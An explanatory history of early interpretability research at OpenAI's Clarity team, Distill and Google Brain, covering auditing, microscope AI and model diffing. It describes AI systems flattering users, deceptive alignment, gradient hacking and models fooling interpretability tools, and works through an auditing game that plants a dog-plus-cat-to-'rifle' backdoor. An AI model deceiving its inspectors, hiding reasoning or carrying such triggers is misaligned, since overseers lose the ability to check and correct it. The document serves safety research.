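# Early Interpretability Research as AI Safety Work: OpenAI's Clarity Team, the Distill Journal and Microscope AI

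## The researchers, their teams and the ideas they started from

Interpretability research explains a trained AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Between 2015 and 2021, a small group of researchers at OpenAI and at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, did this for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Chris Olah, the best known of them, led OpenAI's interpretability team, the Clarity team. He and Shan Carter also edited Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. Some of the group thought that a better understanding of neural networks would make advanced AI safer. Their most distinctive proposal was microscope AI, in which people would train a model, study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, without needing to let the model act.

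### Image classifiers and the black box

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label. The group did most of its work on InceptionV1, a Google classifier also called GoogLeNet. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) described how the network chooses among 1,000 fixed labels, such as "carbonara", "snorkel" and "frying pan", by passing the image through about ten layers with hundreds of neurons in each.

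A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. If the total is above zero the neuron outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the outputs of earlier neurons (in the first layer, the pixels), the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Researchers call the result the neuron's activation. An image network repeats the same sum at many positions across the picture, so a neuron has a separate activation for each patch. In Carter's examples, one neuron might respond to a dog's ear and another, in an earlier layer, to a high-contrast vertical line. The property a neuron responds to is called a feature.

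The weights determine how simple features combine into complicated ones. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who worked with Olah at OpenAI and later founded the AI company Anthropic with him and others, gives the example of a neuron that detects cars. Its activation depends partly on whether wheel detectors are active below the car. A group of features and the weights connecting them is called a circuit if together they carry out an identifiable computation like this one.

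A training program, rather than an engineer, sets a network's weights. It shows the network labelled photographs, measures how wrong its answers are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the network classifies well, and its makers have a complete list of its weights but don't know what any of them are for. People called such networks black boxes in this sense. In *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, written for Google's general readers, Olah (2018) used dogs as an example. A network could recognise images far more accurately than any program people wrote directly, yet nobody really knew how it told a Retriever from a Beagle or a German Shepherd. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that looking inside was hopeless.

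Weights in a neural network's first layer apply to pixels, so a researcher can plot them and see a pattern. Weights in later layers are harder to read because they connect one neuron to another and mean nothing to a reader who does not know what those neurons detect. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared these weights to a computer program whose variables have lost their definitions. To recover the program, he proposed understanding all the neurons correctly and then the weights between them, a process he described as "not at all easy". InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, which is a lot of work for a small team, but not an absurd amount.

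### The alignment problem

The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, even when the systems become too capable for those people to check everything the systems do. Much of the discussion concerns agents, which are systems that take actions in the world in pursuit of a goal. An oracle or tool AI only produces outputs, such as answers or translations, and leaves the acting to people. Because training rewards good performance, it might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. This is called mesa-optimization, and the model's objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. In deceptive alignment, a model with other goals behaves well in training or testing in order to be deployed. If that can happen, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour later. Amodei likens such testing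 to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. InceptionV1, which only returns a label, gave no cause to worry about either possibility, but the researchers who cared about safety had later and more powerful systems in mind.

Olah was wary of theories about how those systems would fail. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that he had no very confident view of what the safety problem was, that he had often turned out to be wrong about it, and that reasoning about it in advance could easily lead people astray. He preferred to study real networks and find out how they might be unsafe. In the companion interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said he did his work partly for safety and partly out of curiosity about how networks did things that no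 one knew how to program.

### Google Brain, 2014 to 2018

Olah had left university in Toronto and was working on 3D printers with a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for people under 20 to pursue their own projects. He joined a seminar series in the city that Michael Nielsen ran to try out material for a textbook he was writing on neural networks. Deep learning was just taking off after Alex Krizhevsky's image-recognition results of 2012. By Olah's account, Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Jeff Dean then offered him an internship at Google Brain, which lasted two years and led to a job.

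Google Brain had about 30 people at the time, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that very few researchers anywhere were trying to find out what happened inside networks. He named Matthew Zeiler, who had done some work and largely stopped, and Alex Mordvintsev, who became a close collaborator. Mordvintsev got the first DeepDream results, which Google published in 2015 with Olah as second author. Training changes a network's weights, whereas DeepDream keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the activations in a chosen layer. This produced hallucinatory images full of dog-like shapes, which were popular with the public for a month or two. When the researchers generated an image for the label "barbell", it included arms, which suggested that the network had been using arms as evidence for barbells. Olah later said that the team had not really understood what it had found. He compared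 DeepDream to the distorted piece of glass that somebody must have picked up before anyone built a microscope. In this comparison, the usable lens was feature visualization, the group's refined method for generating an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron.

In 2016 Olah co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, the first author, and four others. The paper concerned accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine-learning system did not intend. It listed five research problems: avoiding damaging side effects while a system pursues its task; preventing reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want; supervising a system when checking every action is impractical; exploring without dangerous mistakes; and behaving reliably when conditions differ from those in training. Much of the paper's appeal was that ordinary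 machine-learning researchers could run experiments on these problems. The paper shows that Olah was working on safety two years before he had a team of his own, but it is weak evidence that he already saw interpretability as the answer, because none of the five problems was about looking inside the network.

Distill followed in March 2017. Olah and Carter had been arguing that science carries a "research debt", the effort readers must make because researchers explain their work badly, and they meant the journal to reduce some of it. (The introductions to both 80,000 Hours interviews wrongly date the founding to 2018; the group's tutorial on feature visualization appeared in Distill in 2017.) Carter, a software engineer at Google, worked with Olah on both the journal and the research it published.

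### The Clarity team

After some years at Google, Olah had a definite and, in his word, idiosyncratic idea of how to do interpretability research. He wanted to pursue it with a group and share results openly as they came in. He told 80,000 Hours that, unlike most researchers, he was betting that people could really understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. He, his manager and Dean agreed that Google was probably not the best place for this work, and he went to OpenAI to found the Clarity team.

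The team's start date of October 2018 is fairly secure. Olah gave a talk at MIT CSAIL, *Interpretability and Safety* (2018), on 14 September. According to the speaker's biography that MIT CSAIL published for it, he was about to join OpenAI in October "to start a new interpretability team there". The biography describes a plan a few weeks ahead and does not show when the team took the name Clarity. The name was in use by November 2019, when two members used it in public.

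In March 2019, Google and OpenAI researchers published their first large joint work after the move, on activation atlases, which are maps of the features in a layer. Carter worked on it at Google, and Olah and Ludwig Schubert at OpenAI. In OpenAI's announcement, Olah and his co-authors presented the collaboration as an example of companies working together on "safety-relevant research".

On 1 November 2019, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher posting as evhub (2019), gave other alignment researchers a fuller version of the safety argument in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a summary of what Olah had told him. Olah commented that the summary was accurate, but said that whatever was new in these views belonged more to a community loosely clustered around Distill than to him. He said the microscope idea owed a great deal to Carter and Nielsen, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.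 He added that not everyone in that community shared his opinions on safety and strategy, so his views should not be attributed to the Clarity team or Distill's contributors as a whole. Another commenter asked whether anyone had tried to turn even a toy network into readable code. Gabriel Goh, who introduced himself as working "in Clarity at OpenAI", replied that the team was already attempting this on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

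That attempt became public in March 2020 as the Circuits thread, a series of short Distill articles on individual features and circuits in InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Michael Petrov and others wrote the opening article, *Zoom In*. Hubinger recommended it to alignment researchers in a forum post also titled *Zoom In*, and credited the article to Olah and the rest of the Clarity team.

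The clearest list of the team's members dates from three months later, when CVPR (2020), a computer-vision conference, held an online tutorial on interpretable machine learning. On his last slide, Olah thanked the Clarity team and named Schubert, Cammarata, Goh and Petrov, which makes five people including him. He listed Carter and Mordvintsev separately among eight "friends at other orgs", who also included Arvind Satyanarayan, the MIT professor who had hosted his 2018 talk. Nielsen, an early mentor and source of ideas, is on neither list. A wider circle had formed by then in a public chat channel for circuits research. By Olah's count, the channel had more than 300 members, of whom about 20 were active and about 10 were doing their own research projects.

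### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020 OpenAI released *Microscope*, a website whose name is confusingly similar to that of the microscope AI proposal. The site is a public collection of visualizations covering every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models. OpenAI called these models "model organisms", by analogy with the few species, such as the fruit fly, that biologists study intensively so that they can compare results. According to InfoQ (2020), the site shows each model as a graph whose nodes are layers. Inside a layer, a visitor can look up a single unit and see the images that feature visualization generates for it, the real pictures that activate it most strongly, and plots of its responses to families of synthetic images. OpenAI built the site so that researchers discussing a neuron could look it up and point to it without first running the code to visualize it.

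The Microscope website is a reference work for people who study neural networks. Microscope AI is a proposal to use advanced AI models for what they have learned about the world, in medicine or physics for example. The website might help someone learn to read models, which the proposal requires. But its release did not test the proposal, and the number of neurons it displays is not evidence for or against it.

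### The departures

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". That project was Anthropic. The announcement does not mention Olah or the Clarity team, but commenters in a forum thread from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, reported that Olah had announced his own departure on Twitter. According to the 2021 interviews, he led OpenAI's interpretability team until that December.

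Olah led the team from about October 2018 to December 2020. It is less clear when the team ended. It may have continued after he left, and work from the OpenAI period was still coming out in March 2021, when Distill published a study of neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs images with captions. OpenAI has also had an interpretability team since then. Mossing leads it, according to *Dan Mossing*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. It is uncertain whether this team grew out of Clarity or started afresh.

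In July 2021 Distill's editors put the journal on hiatus. By then Olah was at Anthropic. According to Amodei, the company's founders had made interpretability a central part of its work and had shifted the research from vision models to language models.

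## The case that understanding networks makes AI safer

The fullest early argument that interpretability research could reduce the dangers of advanced AI is Hubinger's summary of Olah's views, which he posted as evhub in 2019 after a long exchange with Olah. Hubinger warned that the summary was his own interpretation, though Olah called it "pretty accurate". Hubinger also added some of his own thoughts, mostly about how Olah's tools might help with other researchers' alignment proposals.

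Olah had named four benefits, which the post gives in his order of importance:

1. Developers can audit a model before they deploy it, and discard it if it has learned the wrong thing.
2. Researchers can design models deliberately, by understanding why they work.
3. Trainers can give a model feedback on how it reaches its answers as well as on the answers.
4. People can use models as microscopes, studying what they have learned instead of letting them act.

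Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, so he was relying mostly on the other three reasons. Daniel Filan, who reviewed evhub's post for the forum about a year later, agreed that those three were good reasons to do the work. His main doubt was whether anyone could understand powerful AI systems at all.

### Auditing a model before deployment

Olah compared auditing to a mulligan, a free second shot in a friendly game of golf. Developers train a model and then examine it with every interpretability tool they have. If they find it has learned a dangerous proxy, they discard it and train another. A proxy is something that correlated with the intended goal during training but doesn't elsewhere. The network that had used arms as evidence for barbells had learned a harmless proxy.

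*Transparency and AGI safety*, a forum post from about January 2021 that drew on the Clarity team's work, argued for looking inside models because the alternatives fell short. Developers can search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on those, but nobody can guarantee that the search will find every failure. They can also try to prove that the model behaves properly on every possible input, but this requires a description of all those inputs, which seems out of reach for a system that can take in and produce almost anything. The post acknowledged that this reasoning was not a proof and that there might be other methods nobody had thought of.

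The author also gave the example of a company that builds an AI system to run a paperclip factory, inspects it, and finds that it has been learning how to make biological weapons. The company would then decide not to let it run the factory. One commenter objected that a dangerous system might come up with its catastrophic plan only after deployment. The author replied that a model whose weights no longer change can plan only with the knowledge already in them, and that developers would have to monitor a model that kept learning. This is a good answer for a closed system, but a model with fixed weights can still pick up new facts if it can read documents while it works. It can also combine facts that each looked harmless to the inspectors. The example also depends on reading off everything a network knows, which the author conceded nobody was close to doing.

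The Clarity team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably, without relying on luck. Hubinger reported that the team was measuring its progress with an auditing game, in which one researcher modifies a network and a second uses interpretability tools to work out exactly what changed. The second researcher receives only the modified network and can't look at any cases where it makes mistakes. In the post's example, the modified classifier labels any image that contains both a dog and a cat as a rifle.

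The arithmetic of a neuron shows how such a modification could work. Suppose the network has one neuron that outputs 1 when there is a dog in the picture and another that outputs 1 when there is a cat. The first researcher could add a third:

new activation = max(0, dog + cat − 1)

The new neuron's activation is max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 for a dog alone, 0 for a cat alone, and 1 for both together. A large positive weight from this neuron to the label "rifle" then makes the classifier label pictures of both animals as rifles. It still classifies pictures of a single animal correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal very little unless many of its pictures showed both.

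The second researcher could work backwards from the labels. The "rifle" label ought to depend on detectors for features such as barrels and stocks, so a neuron whose feature visualization was full of fur and whiskers would look out of place. Its weights would lead back to the dog and cat detectors, and the constant of −1 would show that it needed both to activate. Guessing would mean choosing among about 500 million possible modifications of this one type, because 1,000 labels give 499,500 possible trigger pairs, each with 998 possible wrong labels.

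A real opponent probably wouldn't leave such a tidy neuron behind. If the first researcher retrained the network on mislabelled pictures, the change might be spread over thousands of weights. The game is also easier than a real audit because the second researcher knows that someone deliberately planted a flaw. Developers who audit a new model don't know whether it has a flaw, and any flaw it has came from training and may not fit a description as short as "dogs and cats become rifles".

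Olah hoped that success in this adversarial setting would carry over to finding alignment problems. In the game, though, the first researcher makes the change and the classifier does nothing to hide it. Hubinger therefore cautioned that auditing gives developers a second chance as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools, and a deceptively aligned AI might do so. So auditing is most likely to work on models that have learned the wrong thing without concealing it, but many alignment researchers were more worried about concealment. Starting early may help, and Hubinger thought developers should ideally audit continuously as they built more capable systems, rather than first look for flaws just before release.

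Ben Pace, commenting on evhub's post, raised a difficulty that does not depend on deception. He pointed out that even if researchers turned a network into readable code, it is very hard to secure a codebase that wasn't built with security in mind. He thought a little more transparency would not necessarily bring a little more security.

By 2021 Olah described the benefit more modestly. At best, he told 80,000 Hours, researchers would understand a powerful system completely and be confident that nothing unsafe was going on in it. Failing that, they might still understand one part well enough to tell whether the model was being manipulative. The mulligan was only the next fallback, in which they would catch problems with some probability, without claiming to catch them all. Weak audits could also show how common safety problems were becoming as systems grew more powerful.

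Catching some problems is still useful. Suppose that 20 of every 100 training runs produce a flawed model, and that an audit detects half of the flawed models and never rejects a sound one. Discarding the models that fail leaves 80 sound ones and 10 flawed ones, so the chance of deploying a flawed model drops from 20% to about 11%. The remaining 10 have flaws that the tools cannot detect. If every flawed model can pass the audit, the chance stays at 20% and developers gain only false confidence.

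Filan asked in his review how well the auditors had done since 2019, but nobody answered him in the thread. The post has no scores either, so although it supports the auditing game as a good way to test interpretability tools, it gives little evidence about whether the tools of the time would have passed. Researchers later played versions of the game with language models.

### Deliberate design

In 2019 machine-learning researchers mostly made progress by trying many techniques on a standard benchmark and keeping whatever raised the score. Olah wanted them to look inside a model, find out why it worked, and use that knowledge to build a better one. Hubinger presented the safety benefit as a by-product of this, since people who know why their system works should have a better idea of where it will fail and how to prevent that.

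Olah also expected researchers' standards to change, which he thought might matter a great deal, although it would be harder to see. It was completely normal for researchers not to know how their own models worked. If they got used to understanding even part of a model, they might start to find it alarming not to understand the rest. Olah compared this to building bridges. Someone who has only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood may see nothing wrong with a bigger pile. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice if the next bridge had no such analysis.

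A bridge engineer can work out from the design whether the bridge will stand. Interpretability researchers in 2019 had no comparable method for neural networks, so the analogy is a better argument for the value of such analysis than for its feasibility. Changing a field's standards also requires many researchers to change their habits, and Distill was partly an attempt to get them to do so.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, thought this way of working hardly needed a special argument. He wrote that people build useful things by understanding the parts and putting them together on purpose, and that things put together at random either fail or have unintended effects. He thought this was true in practically every field of science and engineering, and that machine learning looked like an exception only because outsiders did not see all the random combinations that had failed.

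### Feedback on how a model reaches its answer

The argument for the third benefit dates from the group's time at Google. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) noted that many things people want from a model are hard to express as a formula, with making interesting art as an extreme example. One solution is to train the model on people's judgements of its outputs, but people can only correct faults they notice. A bias may affect all of a model's outputs so slightly that no single one looks wrong. Or the model may be making decisions in a bad way whose consequences never come up during training.

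The article proposed that people should judge the decision process too, through an interface that shows what is happening inside. One of its basic tools was attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to an answer. The authors used a simple version:

attribution = activation × (change in the label's score ÷ change in the activation)

If a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 3, and each extra unit of activation raises the score for "Labrador retriever" by 0.5, its attribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. That rate is measured over a very small change in activation, so the attribution is only approximate when neurons affect one another in complicated ways.

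Almost all of the article's techniques are differentiable. This means that a training program can calculate how to shift each weight to change what the interface shows, just as it does to correct a wrong answer. A trainer could therefore ask it to minimise a combined quantity:

total loss = error in the answer + λ × penalty for bad reasoning

The number λ sets the weight given to the reasoning. For instance, researchers could penalise attribution from arm detectors to the "barbell" label to stop a classifier from using arms to recognise barbells. Olah compared this kind of feedback to asking students to show their work.

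In the same passage, the article warned that trainers would be optimizing the model to look right in the interface, and that "this may lead to the model fooling us". This could happen without the model intending any deception. In the barbell case, training could lower the penalty by making the network stop relying on arms, or by moving the information about arms into neurons that the interface does not recognise as arm detectors. The combined loss does not distinguish between the two. The article noted that people had discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.

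*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also described weaknesses that training could exploit. Many neurons in GoogLeNet had no single clean meaning, and some responded to a mixture such as cats and cars. Recent research had found many attribution methods unreliable. The paper described attribution as well-founded between neighbouring layers and reasonably consistent between high-level features and the output, but acknowledged that training against these tools would put them in an adversarial setting. That setting may require more accuracy than exploratory research does.

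Hubinger recognised the risk of a model that only looks transparent, but weighed it against the benefit of steering training away from models that nobody could interpret. He also saw a possible use in informed oversight, the problem of giving a supervisor enough insight into a model's reasoning to judge its actions. If developers train a model to satisfy a set of tools, a clean result from those tools means less in an audit, so they would need to keep some tools out of training. Later researchers tested training against internal signals in language models.

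Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that the method would be efficient. He said that turning a network into readable code and then correcting it through feedback sounded like "programming by nudging", and asked why this would be better than starting with random code and gradually altering it until it became an AI. He wondered whether Olah was counting on future techniques that would learn from much less feedback.

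### Model diffing

The Clarity team was also working on model diffing, which means comparing two models to find how their concepts differ. It is named after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had suggested interfaces that would show how a model changes during training or when someone adapts it to a new task, but noted that matching corresponding neurons in two different models would be hard. Hubinger thought a supervisor could use model diffing to follow a model's development throughout training. He hoped it might also help against gradient hacking, in which a model influences how its own training changes it.

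Model diffing suits auditing because it reduces the amount that people have to inspect. If they already trust an old version, they can concentrate on what is new. Five years after Hubinger's post, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, tried it on language models at Anthropic, with Olah as a co-author. A crosscoder is a separate network that has to describe the activations of both models using a single list of features. For models A and B and a piece of text x, it works as follows:

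f(x) = max(0, E_A a_A(x) + E_B a_B(x) + b)

a_A(x) ≈ D_A f(x) + c_A

a_B(x) ≈ D_B f(x) + c_B

Here a_A(x) and a_B(x) are the two models' activations, f(x) lists how active each feature is, and b, c_A and c_B are constants. The crosscoder learns the weights E, which calculate the features, and the weights D_A and D_B, which rebuild each model's activations from those features. Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping most features at zero for any given text. Researchers can then compare each feature's weights in D_A and D_B. A feature with large weights in D_A and almost none in D_B is probably specific to model A. Lindsey and colleagues described their diffing results as very preliminary. They reported promising signs but did not understand many of the features.

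Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reported a crosscoder for comparing models with different architectures. Ordinary crosscoders tend to force a match between the two models and so miss features that only one of them has. The new version reserves part of its feature list for each model. Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, who wrote the post, compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found a feature specific to Qwen for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. When they amplified it, Qwen made strongly pro-government statements. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism was less convincing as an explanation of normal behaviour, because amplifying it produced assertions of American superiority but suppressing it had no notable effect.

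The method found the Chinese feature in all five runs and the American one in four. A single comparison can produce thousands of features that appear in only one model, and only a small fraction may matter. Anthropic presented the Chinese feature as an example of the "unknown unknowns" that ordinary tests miss. But the researchers had chosen the comparison because of an earlier finding that another Chinese model refused to answer questions on such topics, so they had a good idea of what they might find. They suggested that the method might have caught the excessive flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, but did not test this. As of March 2026 they had not applied it to the most advanced models.

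### Whether the research speeds up dangerous AI

If researchers can use interpretability to build better models, they can also use it to build more powerful ones. Many safety researchers worry that capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, are advancing faster than anyone's ability to make the systems safe. Hubinger raised this objection to Olah's programme and said the programme probably would speed up capabilities. Olah agreed that this was partly bad but was willing to bet that the good would outweigh the bad.

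Olah's argument considered whether deliberate design would win out over automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. If deliberate design wins, he argued, capabilities advance faster, but researchers also adopt a way of working that he expected to help alignment a great deal. If automated search wins, interpretability brings neither the faster progress nor that benefit to alignment, but developers can still use it for auditing.

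In the comments on evhub's post, a user called Raemon found this clever and was cautious about it for that reason. He suggested that it could fail because some understanding might be more dangerous than none. Perhaps nobody can reach general intelligence, the ability to do most of what humans can do, with models they do not understand. Moderately careful design might then be enough to reach it, but not enough to make it safe.

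Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, and that researchers' own blind methods were already proving powerful. He doubted that a lack of understanding would stop them permanently, though it might make things much harder. He also compared the routes to advanced AI to roads that differ in length and in how easy they are to make safe. He argued that transparency research opens up new roads that are easier to make safe. If one of them is also the shortest, people who care only about speed will take it anyway, and everyone will be better off. The reply omits that a shorter road leaves less time for all other safety work, so it has to be a good deal safer to be worth taking.

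Shah thought Raemon was giving too much weight to a remote possibility. He argued that understanding AI systems better directly makes people more likely to build systems that do what they want. Raemon's worry required the extra assumption that there is a dangerous middle zone and that researchers are currently below it, and Shah said he discounted arguments steeply for each additional step. He added that if the zone existed, alignment would look hopeless, because researchers would have to pass through it, and the only sensible responses would be to race through it or to work in secret. Shah conceded that his outlook would be much less accurate if AI improved in a sudden jump instead of gradually. Raemon still gave moderate probability to a middle zone, and the two did not resolve their disagreement, which was largely about whether researchers would have time to learn from systems they only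 partly understood.

Steven Byrnes questioned an assumption in Olah's argument by distinguishing between understanding the weights and activations of a trained model and understanding why a particular architecture or training method suits a task. He thought that understanding trained models was great for safety, and that understanding designs did a lot for capabilities but little for safety. He also expected the field to get better at design without any help, and expected researchers who understood their designs to beat those who relied on automated search. On this view, Olah should keep studying trained models, since nobody else was likely to do it, and had little reason to worry about speeding up design.

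Olah accepted the distinction but said many people expected one kind of understanding to lead to the other. Researchers typically learn from an experiment only whether the model's error went up or down, which he put at one or two bits of information. If they understood the resulting model, they could learn far more from each attempt. In InceptionV1, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so adding neurons there might help a model detect 3D shape better.

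Olah acknowledged, however, that his team had studied the model for a long time and come up with only a suggestion that extra neurons might help in one respect. Meanwhile, somebody else had added a lot of layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. This was why Olah expected interpretability to help safety well before it sped up capabilities. He said he would be more cautious with the argument if he saw interpretability already speeding up capabilities.

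In 2018 Olah also asked machine-learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. He concluded that interpretability research would take off once they could, and acknowledged that it would start to help capabilities at the same point. This makes it awkward to recruit the field to interpretability, because the result most likely to attract other researchers is also the one safety researchers have most reason to fear.

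### Whether it has improved model design

The best example Olah could offer of his approach having already improved capabilities was a paper he co-wrote on image generation. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explained why images made by neural networks often contain a faint checkerboard pattern. These networks usually start with a small, rough image and enlarge it in stages. In deconvolution, each point in the smaller image contributes to a square of the larger one. If the width of the squares is not a multiple of the distance between their centers, they overlap unevenly, which produces the checkerboard.

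If each square is three pixels wide and starts two pixels after the last, the first square in a row covers pixels 1 to 3, the second 3 to 5 and the third 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 get painted twice and their neighbours only once. The same thing happens down the columns, so some pixels get four times as much paint as others, in a checkerboard pattern. In principle a network could learn weights that cancel this out, but in practice this proved difficult. The paper's solution was to enlarge the image first, by copying the nearest pixels, and then apply an ordinary layer. The patterns disappeared, both in networks that generate new images and in ones that redraw a photograph in an artistic style.

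Olah found it striking that the improvement had less to do with a benchmark score than with getting models to do what people intended. The case gives only weak support to the idea that reading trained models leads to better designs. The checkerboards were visible in networks with random weights, before any training, and the article explains them by working through the arithmetic of the architecture. This did not require finding out what any neuron had learned, so by Byrnes's distinction it was a case of understanding a design. The same operation also adds noise to feature visualizations and DeepDream images, which links the article to the group's other work, but the article does not show that studying learned features led to the solution.

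Researchers have since used interpretability to improve models, though in a rather different way from what Olah had in mind. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) described using attributions to make a neural network generalize better, or to distil it into a simpler model. Their attributions explain a single prediction by scoring features and combinations of features. This is useful evidence that explanations can be used in training, but the method doesn't require working out a network's circuits.

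Attempts to design networks that are easier to read have gone less well. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, discuss efforts to build language models in which each neuron has one meaning. One group changed the formula for a neuron's output and got more such neurons, but the remaining neurons became harder to interpret. Neurons that mix several meanings also let a model represent more concepts with the same computing power, so a developer who insists on readable neurons may need a larger model. Bereska and Gavves thought this could be impractical until researchers had orders of magnitude more computing power. Olah's all-or-nothing argument did not allow for this trade-off between readability and capability.

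Bereska and Gavves still listed capability gains among the risks of interpretability. Around the start of 2021, a commenter on *Transparency and AGI safety* had taken the opposite view and recommended the field to newcomers set on working in AI, because it was among the areas that did least to advance capabilities. The examples above fit the commenter's view better, since none is a large capability gain that came from reading a trained network. But they are a small sample, and companies that improve their models this way may not say so publicly. Anthropic proposed its 2026 diffing method for auditors and said it might be particularly useful for checking models whenever a developer updates them.

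## The proposal to use models as microscopes instead of agents

Three of the benefits on Olah's list, auditing, deliberate design and feedback on reasoning, would help developers who go on to deploy a model. The fourth, studying a model instead of letting it act, would change the model's purpose. Olah had been thinking about using neural networks this way for years before anyone presented it as a safety measure.

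### From telescopes to microscopes

In January 2015, while he was an intern at Google, Olah published the essay *Visualizing Representations*. Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called a representation, and in a large network these lists are far too long to plot directly. Olah used t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat page and keeps similar ones close together as far as possible, to map the numbers a network had learned for English Wikipedia articles. The map had large regions for sports, music, films and species, and smaller ones for subjects such as tennis and human proteins.

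The map shows something about Wikipedia as well as the network. Olah compared this to looking through a telescope. He wrote that people can learn about the telescope by watching how it magnifies the sky, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". Researchers had long wanted to visualize neural networks, but he thought almost nobody had explored the converse, using neural networks to visualize data.

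Word embeddings gave him an example with more content. An embedding assigns each word a list of a couple of hundred numbers, learned from how people use the word in text. The differences between these lists often have a meaning too:

v(woman) − v(man) ≈ v(queen) − v(king)

Olah took the difference between "man" and "woman" and looked for the words furthest in each direction. Words about the military and leadership were at the masculine end, and words about childbirth, romance and healthcare were at the feminine end. He read this as a fact about the culture that produced the text, and hoped sociologists might use the method. He warned that the results depended on which texts the model had learned from and how well it had learned.

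Another of Olah's examples shows how this can go wrong. When he and his colleagues looked inside a network that translated English into French, they were surprised to find that its representation of a sentence depended mostly on the first word. This was a fact about the network and taught them nothing about French. Olah suggested that it might reflect when they had read out the numbers, just as the network was about to produce its first French word. He expected flaws like this, scratches on the telescope's lens, to be easy to see. This one was easy because everyone already knows that the meaning of a sentence isn't all in its first word. In a subject that nobody understands yet, it would be much harder to tell whether a finding was about the subject or only about the network.

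Olah wanted to extend human thought. He quoted the interface designer Bret Victor, who had described microscopes and telescopes as tools that adapt the world to human senses and suggested that other tools could do the same for thoughts people cannot otherwise think. Olah believed that good interfaces could determine whether AI became "a black box or a cognitive tool that extends the human mind". He wasn't sure that his own first attempt, the map of Wikipedia, was very useful.

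Nielsen had influenced this part of the essay, and in December 2017 he and Carter developed the idea in the Distill article *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They contrasted two views of what computers are for. In "cognitive outsourcing", a person gives the machine a problem and gets back an answer, as from an oracle. In "cognitive transformation", the machine provides new concepts and operations that people learn to think with.

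Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. It used a neural network that had learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe each one with 40 numbers, although a single letter of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096. To make a font bolder, the tool did some arithmetic on those 40 numbers:

bolding vector = average of the bold examples − average of the non-bold examples

bolder font = original font + k × bolding vector

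The number k sets how bold the result should be. When the tool made a capital "A" bolder, it lowered the bar and thickened the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which kept the enclosed space open. Professional designers often do this to make the letter easier to read, but nobody had programmed the rule into the network.

Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that the rule was "merely implicit in the model", and that an explicit statement of it would be better. A user of the font tool benefits from the rule without learning what it is. Carter and Nielsen could recognise it in the finished letters because type designers already followed it. They speculated that a much more powerful model, trained on paintings made before cubism, might let people who explored it discover cubism, but said this was beyond the models of the time. They also reported that in some models of faces, adding a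 smile made a face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. People can therefore interpret a model correctly and still form a false belief about the world.

By November 2019, when Evan Hubinger summarised Olah's views, the idea was known as microscope AI, a name Cammarata gave it, and Olah saw it as an alternative to building agents. He had noticed that people in AI safety often talked about avoiding a race in which developers neglect caution, yet seemed to have accepted that somebody had to build agents, the systems they considered most dangerous. Hubinger named Eric Drexler, who had proposed a collection of specialised AI services instead, as a notable exception. Olah proposed training a model to predict data, inspecting it to see what it had learned, and using those insights to decide what to do.

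### How a microscope differs from an oracle

Olah liked to explain the difference with Google Translate. Ordinarily, it is an oracle or tool AI, because its value lies in the translations it outputs. The microscope would be an interface that gives people access to all the knowledge of languages implicit in the same system. A linguist using it would hope to learn how French works, perhaps including regularities that no grammar book mentions.

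The same network could serve as a microscope or an agent, so "microscope" describes a way of using a model rather than a particular design. Using a model as a microscope relies on the same tools as auditing it, but the aim is to learn about whatever the model was trained on rather than about the model itself.

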